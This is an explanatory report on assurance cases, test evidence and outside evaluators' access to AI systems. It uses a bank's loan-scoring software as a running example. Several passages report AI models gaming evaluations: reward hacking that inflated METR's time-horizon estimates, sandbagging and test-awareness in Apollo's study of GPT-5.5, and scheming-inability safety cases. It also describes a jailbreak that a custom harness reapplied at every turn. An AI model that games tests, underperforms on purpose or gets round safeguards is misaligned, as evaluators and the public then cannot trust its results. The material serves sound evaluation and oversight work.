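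However, both Mayne et al. and Hong and Roth found that imperfect explanations improve predictions on average. This justifies using them to help developers find faults, where one misleading explanation among many does little damage. It is a weaker justification for using them in refusal notices, because applicants who are misled do not benefit from the accuracy of other people's notices.

The bank can avoid much of the problem by checking each notice before sending it. Its software can change each factor the notice names, rescore the application, and refer the case to staff if the result doesn't match the notice. For a model with a fixed set of inputs, this takes a few extra calculations. It is much harder for a language model's free text, which may give reasons that correspond to no single input. Where nobody can check explanations case by case and a wrong one could deprive someone of a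 loan or a job, the objection seems right, and the requirement should be for something else.

### When to require a simpler model, logs or test results

Rudin proposes two rules. The stricter one would ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She says complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income and debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data.

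Loan scoring fits this description, so a bank could reasonably require its supplier to build a points table as well and report both error rates. If the table makes 81 errors per 1,000 applications and the neural network makes 80, the bank should buy the table. If the network makes only 50, the bank faces a trade-off and should record the reason for its choice. The argument is weaker for free text and images, where complex models have a larger advantage. A simple model also has to be short. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the full eight-factor formula were worse at predicting the model's output than those in the other groups.

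Some questions don't require an explanation method. A complaints handler who wants to know which version of the software scored an applicant, and on what inputs, needs a log. An auditor who asks whether the software works for self-employed people needs error rates for that group, because the reasons for individual refusals don't show how well it works for the group as a whole.

Tests can also replace a language model's explanation of its own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts and reran models to find what caused unexpected behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 gave a wrong description of what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused the error. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2. Three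 tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predict the effects of such edits.

A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications could test whether applicants' names affect the summaries by swapping the names in 500 files, rerunning them and counting how many summaries change. The result would be better evidence than a model-generated statement that names are ignored.

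Test results about other people still don't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. If she has a right to reasons and no explanation method meets its criteria, the bank needs either a simpler model or an employee who makes the decision and writes down the reasons.

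## What must an evaluator know before confidence in a system is justified?

The loan company gives the bank's auditor a one-page report showing that its refusal notices passed the fidelity test. All 200 named the right three inputs, which meets the acceptance criterion. How much confidence this justifies depends on facts the report may leave out, such as how the company picked the 200 applications and whether the test could have caught a wrong notice. An assurance case sets out these dependencies so that others can check them.

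### The parts of an assurance case

Assurance cases come from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

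*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a strict version of the assurance case that researchers have since applied to AI. The case is a tree with a top claim, such as "fewer than 2 in 100 of the notices that version 4.2 issues this year name the wrong inputs". Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports the lowest sub-claims. A side claim states an assumption that a step in the argument needs, often that the list of sub-claims is complete.

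A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the tree. It may rebut a claim by showing that it is false, as the auditor would if he checked 1,000 letters and found 100 wrong. Or it may undercut the evidence, so that the claim could still be true but is no longer supported, as would happen if the company had tested last year's version.

Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must be true. Any doubt about that claim must then be a doubt about a sub-claim or the side claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) contains a looser step. Its top claim is that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and one of its two main sub-claims is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports this sub-claim with evidence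 but no argument, so readers must guess why the evidence should be enough.

### Working backwards from the claim

The auditor can turn the tree into a list of questions by asking, for each step, what would make it false and what information would reveal that. The table shows this for the claim about the notices.

| Step in the argument | What would make it false | What would reveal that |
|---|---|---|
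| The test script can recognise a wrong notice | The script repeats a mistake in the code that writes the notices | Results of running the script on notices with planted errors |
| The 200 applications resemble this year's | The company drew them from a period with few self-employed applicants | The make-up of the sample and of this year's applicants |
| The bank runs the version that the company tested | The company changed the software after the test | A file-by-file comparison of the two copies |
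| All 200 notices passed | The company discarded earlier runs that had failures | A record of every run, including abandoned ones |
| Nothing else could make the notices wrong (side claim) | The bank's letter template alters the reasons | A search for other causes by someone outside the team |

The right-hand column lists what the auditor needs to know. The company's one-page report covers only part of the fourth step. Most of the other items concern the test and its history, so even a complete model card might leave them out.

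An evaluator needs to know about abandoned test runs because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored. The useful claim is that the system passed that many in a row and that no other failures occurred. They are equally strict about old evidence. In one example, engineers had thoroughly checked a test script against the previous version of a system, but the requirements had since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence no weight until someone finds out what changed, because it doesn't show how the script handles the new requirements.

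An auditor could keep asking such questions forever, since the planted errors also need checking, and so does whoever checks them. Bloomfield and Rushby would let the auditor stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will remain, but the auditor must have identified, examined and accepted them. Which doubts are credible is a matter of judgement, so two careful auditors may stop at different points.

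### What a pass is worth

Evidence is weak if the system would probably have produced it anyway. Take 1,000 scoring systems, of which 100 have a serious defect, so that the prior probability of a defect is 10 per cent. Sound systems pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If defective ones pass half the time, the probability that a system which passed is defective is

P(defect | pass) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.05 / 0.905 ≈ 5.5%

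The table compares this with a useless test and a better one. The last column gives Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of the weight of evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe. It is the difference between the two pass rates divided by their sum, so it is zero when the test can't separate sound systems from defective ones.

| Share of defective systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Defective systems that pass | Chance of a defect after a pass | Weight |
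|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 855 | 95 | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% | 0.31 |
| 10% | 855 | 10 | 1.2% | 0.81 |

An auditor who knows only that the software passed can't tell which row of the table applies. If he learns from the test's design that only 10 per cent of defective systems pass, his estimate of the chance of a defect falls from 5.5 to 1.2 per cent, although the software and its result haven't changed. He could instead learn that the top row applies, in which case the pass is no evidence either way. The company can help by planting defects in 40 copies of its software and reporting how many still pass, provided the defects resemble real ones.

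The prior probability of a defect matters too. If 30 per cent of such systems were defective, even the better test would leave a 4.3 per cent chance of a defect. Few auditors have a reliable figure for the prior, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. They find it useful enough to ask whether the chance of seeing the evidence would be low, medium or high if the claim were false.

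### Counting trials without a failure

The first section's bound of about 1.5 per cent for 200 faultless notices, at 95 per cent confidence, has a shortcut that works for any number of trials. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

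To show that fewer than 1 notice in 1,000 is wrong, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show fewer than 1 in a million, it needs 3 million trials, so testing alone can rarely support a claim that a disaster is very unlikely.

The rule requires independent trials that resemble real use. If the 200 applications are ten near-identical versions of each of 20 applications, and the software treats near-copies alike, the company has effectively run only 20 trials. The bound is then about 14 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. Independence also fails if the company fixes the software after each failure and reruns the same 200 applications, because a run without failures may show only that the company has fixed those cases.

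In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). They judged that the tests of the model's stealth were less independent than their number suggested.

Doubts also accumulate across an argument. If the auditor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five steps in the notice example, and the steps are independent, his confidence in the whole is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They needed 99.3 per cent confidence in every component to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. They doubted that anyone could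 reach this level for a component that involves predicting the future, such as whether executives would really take a profitable model offline within a day. Separate lines of argument for the same claim would help, because the claim can still be supported if one of them fails.

The same researchers tried to estimate such doubts with a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, playing experts from different fields. The panel put the chance that developers would have a disincentive to shut a model down at 67 per cent. The estimate varied little over ten runs, so the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts.

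A simpler measure is to count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 4|5 means that the team has resolved four of the five doubts, or "defeaters", it found. This is easy to report, but it gives a spelling mistake and a broken test script equal weight, and a team can improve its score by searching less thoroughly for defeaters.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

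OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) lists several known defeaters, so an evaluator of an advanced AI model doesn't have to discover every one alone. It also separates three kinds of claim, each of which needs its own test setup. Test results depend heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps.

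| Claim | Test setup | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | The harness, tools, effort and cost, and why they are a fair stand-in for real use |
| Comparison: system A does better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen in advance | All of these, and the known limitations |
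| Safeguards: the protections withstand a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | The safeguards tested, and the attacker's strategy, harness and budget |

A test result that supports one kind of claim may not support another. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved its performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the score showed only the minimum the model could do. A developer couldn't use it to claim that the model lacked greater ability.

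OpenAI also suggests that testers report the expected cost per success when they can measure success over repeated attempts. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and each attempt costs $20, a success costs $400 on average, which many criminals could afford.

Safeguard tests can go wrong in a similar way if they use only simple prompts, because the results can then support a claim only about less determined attackers. When the Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak, a way round the model's protections, that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that automatically reapplied the jailbreak at every turn.

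OpenAI wants evaluators to check for five problems in every assessment. In assurance-case terms, each problem undercuts the inference from a score to a claim.

| Problem | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high |
| Contamination | The answers were in the training data, or the model can look them up | Too high |
| Refusals | The model declines tasks that it could do | Too low |
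| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low |
| Broken problems | Tasks have wrong answer keys, missing files or exposed solutions | Either |

Reward hacking can greatly change a result. The non-profit METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model can complete with a given reliability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, then fits a curve to each model's results. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the test, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

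The gap was far wider for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. Without the scoring rule, a reader would have little idea what either number meant.

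Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might lead someone to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It still answered almost everything correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. The result may therefore show how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

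OpenAI has an interest in how models are evaluated because its own are among those tested. Some of its advice works against that interest, since stronger harnesses make a model look more dangerous. Other advice suits the company, such as its request that evaluators of its models run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding product, and its warning that safeguard tests with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. Both points are reasonable, but someone other than the developer should decide how large an attacker's budget to assume.

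The playbook has two larger gaps. In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, or about what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. A model's awareness of being tested matters most for these claims. OpenAI also doesn't say how strong a result has to be, whereas STREAM at least rewards developers for stating which scores would count as strong evidence.

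### A system card for national security buyers

A government agency that buys AI needs its suppliers to answer such questions, preferably in the same order each time. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) present a system card template they designed for this purpose at The Alan Turing Institute. Between June and September 2023, they interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

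Powell and Oswald considered using argument trees like the one for the notices. Such trees put pressure on suppliers to back up their claims, but they are laborious to write and hard to read, and each one has its own structure, so an agency can't easily compare two products. They chose instead a card with a fixed format, with instructions in one column and space for evidence in the other. The completed card serves as the assurance case.

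| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | What the system is, who fills in and reviews the card, and the main concerns |
| Mission and legal compliance | Who will use the system and for what, prohibited uses, options without AI, and the legal basis |
| Supply chain | Who led each stage of development, and where the data, models, hardware and computing power came from |
| Performance and security | Results for the intended use, the reasons for choosing each metric, and evidence of resistance to attack |
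| Ethical considerations | Evidence on fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy |
| Iterative requirements | Staff training, monitoring, error reporting, and dates for updates and reviews |

The agency can complete the section on mission and law on its own, but it needs the supplier's input for the supply chain section. If the supplier won't reveal where its data came from, the agency has to fill in what it can and decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

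One interviewee complained that people can just write an opinion on a model card. To prevent this, Powell and Oswald recommend guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence. Requiring the same tests for every system would make products easy to compare, but this approach suits accuracy better than fairness and can turn into box-ticking. Letting suppliers choose their own methods allows them to adapt the tests to each use, but the choice overwhelms them. As a compromise, Powell and Oswald propose a small collection of methods approved for national security, with advice on choosing between them and examples of completed cards.

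They left this guidance to future work. Agencies also have to set their own red lines, such as whether to reject a supplier that won't disclose its training data. The template therefore specifies what kind of evidence a supplier should send but not how much is enough. A reviewer could narrow that gap by working backwards from each entry, as the auditor did with the notices. The template also requires less information about the tests than OpenAI does. An agency that buys an AI agent today should add questions about the harness, the budget and the five validity checks.

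No single reviewer is likely to have all the necessary skills. The interviewees generally wanted a mix of technical, legal and ethical expertise, and one wanted people close to the intended use to make many of the judgements. Such reviewers are scarce. One industry expert called ignorance within the defence and security sector the biggest obstacle to buying effective systems. Powell and Oswald suggest borrowing experts from other government bodies and separating the people who fill in a card from those who assess it. They also want contracts that let the agency carry out audits and spot checks, and that require suppliers to report faults and keep a snapshot of the system when harm occurs. When they published the framework, nobody had tried it on a real purchase, and their main recommendation was to do so.

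### Confirmation bias

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues call safety cases an example of motivated reasoning, because a developer may want to demonstrate safety more than to find out whether the system is safe. The bias can affect the evidence as well as the argument, for example if a team picks test tasks on which a dangerous ability is unlikely to show. A neat diagram may make the conclusion look better supported than it is. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what everyone wanted to hear.

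Feakins and colleagues think AI developers make this worse by writing safety cases mainly to justify a release. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests before release are only one part of the argument for their safety. If a team starts the case early, it can still change the design when it finds a reason for doubt. This seems right, but starting early doesn't reduce the team's attachment to its own product.

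A more direct remedy is to have other people attack the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that the developer's team first attack its own argument, then hand it to colleagues who didn't work on it, and finally to outsiders, revising it after each round. They mention an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved partly credited the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

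Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. This is easier than arguing that the claim is true, because one strong defeater is enough. For the loan notices, a second auditor might remember that the test changes one input at a time and so can't detect two inputs that matter only in combination. She could then find 50 refused applicants with such a combination and check their notices by hand. If ten are wrong and such applicants make up 15 per cent of refusals, this cause alone makes about 3 per cent of all notices wrong (0.20 × 0.15). The company's claim of fewer than 2 in 100 is then probably false, even though all 200 notices passed the test.

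The review of DeepMind's safety case is a real example of this. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. Each read the case and noted concerns alone before the group discussed them, so that no one's first impression influenced the others. The team also made its own map of routes to severe harm and wrote three countercases.

DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers found a counterexample in the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack it in actual use.

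For most AI reviews, it is too optimistic to compare the two sides, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues do, to defence and prosecution lawyers, whose opposite biases largely cancel out. A court has a judge, and rules that make each side disclose evidence, whereas a developer usually decides both what reviewers see and whether to release the system. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in its case, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. An opponent with so little information will miss defeaters that an insider could have found quickly.

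Somebody also has to understand the result. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a well-organised safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI model can now produce one that nobody understands. They propose that the person who approves a system should write a short assurance case about her own understanding. She would have to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it. She would also have to list what she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. For example, the bank's lending manager might have to predict what would happen to the claim about the notices if the share of self-employed applicants doubled. The researchers devised tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company, but they haven't yet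 given them to anyone who makes such decisions.

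## How much access do evaluators need beyond written documents?

If the loan company's auditor asks for a record of every test run, he gets a document that the company wrote, and the company may have left out a failed run. To find that run, he would need the company to let him search the server logs or question the engineer who ran the test. Evaluators can have four main kinds of access.

| Kind of access | Examples | What the loan auditor could check with it |
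|---|---|---|
| Model | Sending queries, testing a version without safeguards, reading its reasoning, examining its internal calculations | Whether notices for applications he made up name the right inputs |
| Information | Training data, results of internal tests, details of safeguards | Whether the company discarded a run with failures |
| People | Interviews with engineers, managers and safety staff | Whether a manager ignored a failed test to meet a release date |
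| Time and computing | Weeks before release, computing power, a generous limit on queries | Whether a result still holds after 3,000 trials |

More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for less of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that querying a model is a poor way to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves), even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

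### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sorted access into three levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Each level includes everything in the one before. The levels cover access to the model, information and time, but not interviews with staff.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
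| AL1, "black-box" | Queries before release, a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning, safety filters switched off | The developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal test results | Whether basic tests reveal an obvious danger or weakness |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word | Settings used in the product, detailed methods of internal tests | How capable the model is when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities, and whether safeguards withstand targeted attacks |
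| AL3, "white-box" | The values the network computes on the way to an answer, and the ability to change them | Make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | Whether the model has abilities that queries miss, and whether the company's reported results are right |

The second level supports firmer conclusions than the first, as word probabilities illustrate. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the developer lets her see log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word), she can find the dangerous word's value, −6.9, and calculate its probability as *e*⁻⁶·⁹, or about 1 in 1,000. This helps less with long answers, because a model can express the same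 dangerous advice in a huge number of ways.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think companies could already provide AL2. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. There is less evidence for AL3. White-box methods had found hidden behaviour in openly available models, but no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

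The levels reflect both what evaluators need and what companies have been willing to give. AL2 includes no more information on training data than AL1, because no leading company seemed to have disclosed more. Both levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, although Charnock and colleagues say that AL1 evaluators have too little time to design or rerun tests. An evaluator should therefore work out what access is needed to check the claim, as the auditor did with the refusal notices, and not assume that a given level is enough.

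A developer could measure what extra access adds by hiding a fault in a system and seeing which evaluators find it. Marks and colleagues used a similar design in 2025, giving teams different access to a model and having them search for its hidden objective. The loan company could plant a rule that lowers the scores of applicants from one postcode, then give three teams a week to look for anything unfair. The first team could only submit applications, the second would also have the training data, and the third would have both of these and the code. If only the third team found the rule, the bank would have reason to doubt an audit that relied on submitted applications. But the third team might simply be more skilled, and a planted rule may be easier or harder to find than a natural fault. One such experiment therefore can't show how often a given kind of access succeeds.

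### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators with the same access can reach conclusions of very different strength, depending on how much they check rather than take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades an audit of a frontier AI company as a whole, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on it.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | Example of a conclusion | What they could still miss |
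|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information, a few key staff | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff from several departments | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
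| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

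Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and want the most advanced ones to move up to AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They guessed, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

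Both recommended levels depend on the company's honesty. AAL-1 auditors largely take its statements at face value. AAL-2 auditors gather most of their evidence themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. An insurer who suspects a developer of hiding a dangerous model would therefore learn little from a clean AAL-1 report. The top level is for situations with almost no trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are both following an agreement on AI safety.

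The four levels apply to companies because an accurate audit of one system can still be misleading about the company that owns it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might examine a developer's well-behaved public chatbot but never see an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Or the developer might relax a filter after the audit, so the product differs from the one the auditor tested. At AAL-2, auditors check for such changes by building a statistical signature of the model they tested and comparing it with the model customers use.

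### One label, several meanings

The terms for levels of access are not yet consistent enough to use alone in a contract. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It adopts the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues but moves raw reasoning and system prompts from the first level to the second. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind a model's word probabilities, in their lowest level, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access.

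*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses "grey-box" in yet another sense, to mean access to logs, prompts and records of what an AI agent did, but not to the model's internals. A company that deploys someone else's model would typically have this much access. An auditor whose contract promises "grey-box access" could therefore receive the model's internal scores or only a folder of logs, so the contract should list each item the auditor will get.

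### The case against wide access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. In February 2023 Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take the copy back.

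Hurel and colleagues mapped such dangers in three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated how much each kind of access could contribute to risks such as theft of the model, reconstruction of its training methods, and tampering. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Queries were rated among the least dangerous, but still carried a high risk of helping someone get round the safeguards. A competitor could also send huge numbers of queries and train a copy on the answers.

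Developers also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and may delay a release. A model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

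The RUSI ratings are informed judgements, not measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples did not involve evaluators. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers must give, although the report argues for managing access rather than a blanket restriction. The LLaMA leak is the most relevant case, but it is mainly a reason not to hand out copies of a model. Evaluators can do much of their work, including some white-box work, while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

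#### Secure facilities

Evaluators can work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers, or through a connection that lets them run tests without downloading the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend login details that expire automatically and environments that block exports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI audits use a "clean team", as companies often do when buying another firm. Its members may see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also say the testing facility should stop the developer from watching the tests, since a developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass them.

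A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even while programs use it, could in principle hide the evaluator's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

#### Tiered disclosure and redacted reports

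Not everyone on an audit team has to see everything. One specialist could read the list of known ways around the safeguards in a locked room, while her colleagues see only her conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version for everyone else.

Redaction protects secrets, but the public then has to trust the auditor's judgement about evidence it can't see. The more is redacted, the more the auditor's independence matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. This is harsher than the "limited assurance" that Gomez and colleagues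 proposed for internal audits, but it gives the company a stronger reason to cooperate.

These safeguards seem good enough to justify AL2 for evaluators the developer has vetted. The case is weaker for access that lets an outsider alter the model, or for evaluators whose own security is poor. A small assurance firm might have excellent testers and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

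### What the law gives evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has the most detailed terms for outside evaluators. It commits developers that sign it to give independent evaluators of models with systemic risk "sufficient access, information, time and resources". According to Charnock and colleagues, the main terms are:

- **Model:** for monitoring after release, evaluators must get the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their written reasoning.
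- **Information:** where appropriate to the risk and the method, evaluation teams must get the system prompt, the training data, the test sets and past results.
- **Time:** at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so its meaning is open to dispute. It mentions three standards that could qualify: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their own interpretation. They also infer that evaluators should get model versions with few safeguards before release, because the security risks are much the same as after release. A developer could dispute that inference or decline to sign the code, which is voluntary.

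These terms cover only the most powerful general-purpose models, so they don't help the loan company's auditor, and the bank has to secure his access by contract. Regulators can also have little access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator called in after an incident as its typical example of an investigator with black-box access. To see more than inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, the regulator needs whoever holds the model to cooperate.

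The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would depend less on an invitation from the developer. However, the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

### Britain's attempt to list what evaluators need

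Britain has started with the ordinary assurance market, which includes firms that audit products like the loan software. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that these firms often struggle to get the information they need from clients. Some clients want to protect trade secrets or put commercial work first. Others don't realise that their systems pose risks, or have never stored the information in a usable form. Because nobody has written down what an assurance firm needs, clients may also hand over too much and needlessly expose private data.

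The roadmap names five kinds of information:

- the requirements that set the limits of what the system does and what people use it for;
- its inputs, such as training data, and its outputs;
- the algorithm and its parameters;
- the arrangements for monitoring, updating and repairing it;
- documents on how the organisation manages and governs it.

The government accepts that different evaluation services need different amounts of access, from a few documents to a model's inner workings. An auditor who checks whether a bank's refusal notices are accurate needs to run the software, while one who reviews the bank's complaints procedure may need only documents and interviews. The government therefore planned to have a consortium work out the access requirements for each type of service. These requirements would be used in guidelines for clients, which the government might later find ways to enforce.

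BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, which began work in June 2026. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, one of the consortium's five workstreams covers access to information and should deliver a set of requirements in the first year. The founding members include the national accreditation and standards bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, but no AI developer. Industry takes part through an advisory group run by the trade association techUK. This arrangement may make it easier to agree on what evaluators need, but harder to get developers to provide it.

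The requirements were still in preparation when techUK announced a meeting for 28 September 2026 to review progress. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes work on the map of information access, the code of ethics and the skills framework as "underway", and lists the sticking points over information sharing as a topic for discussion.

The consortium may also lose some of its political support. The new prime minister is abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which wrote the roadmap and convened the consortium, and dividing its work among other departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake and warned of confusion unless the government makes clear who is responsible for what. Until the requirements appear, each assurance firm has to negotiate its own list with each client, who is usually also paying for the audit.

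## What happened when developers showed their evidence to outside reviewers?

METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, has negotiated with the largest AI developers over access since 2023. It mainly studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models. METR usually publishes the terms of each engagement, so outsiders can see much of what it received, what developers withheld and who could block publication.

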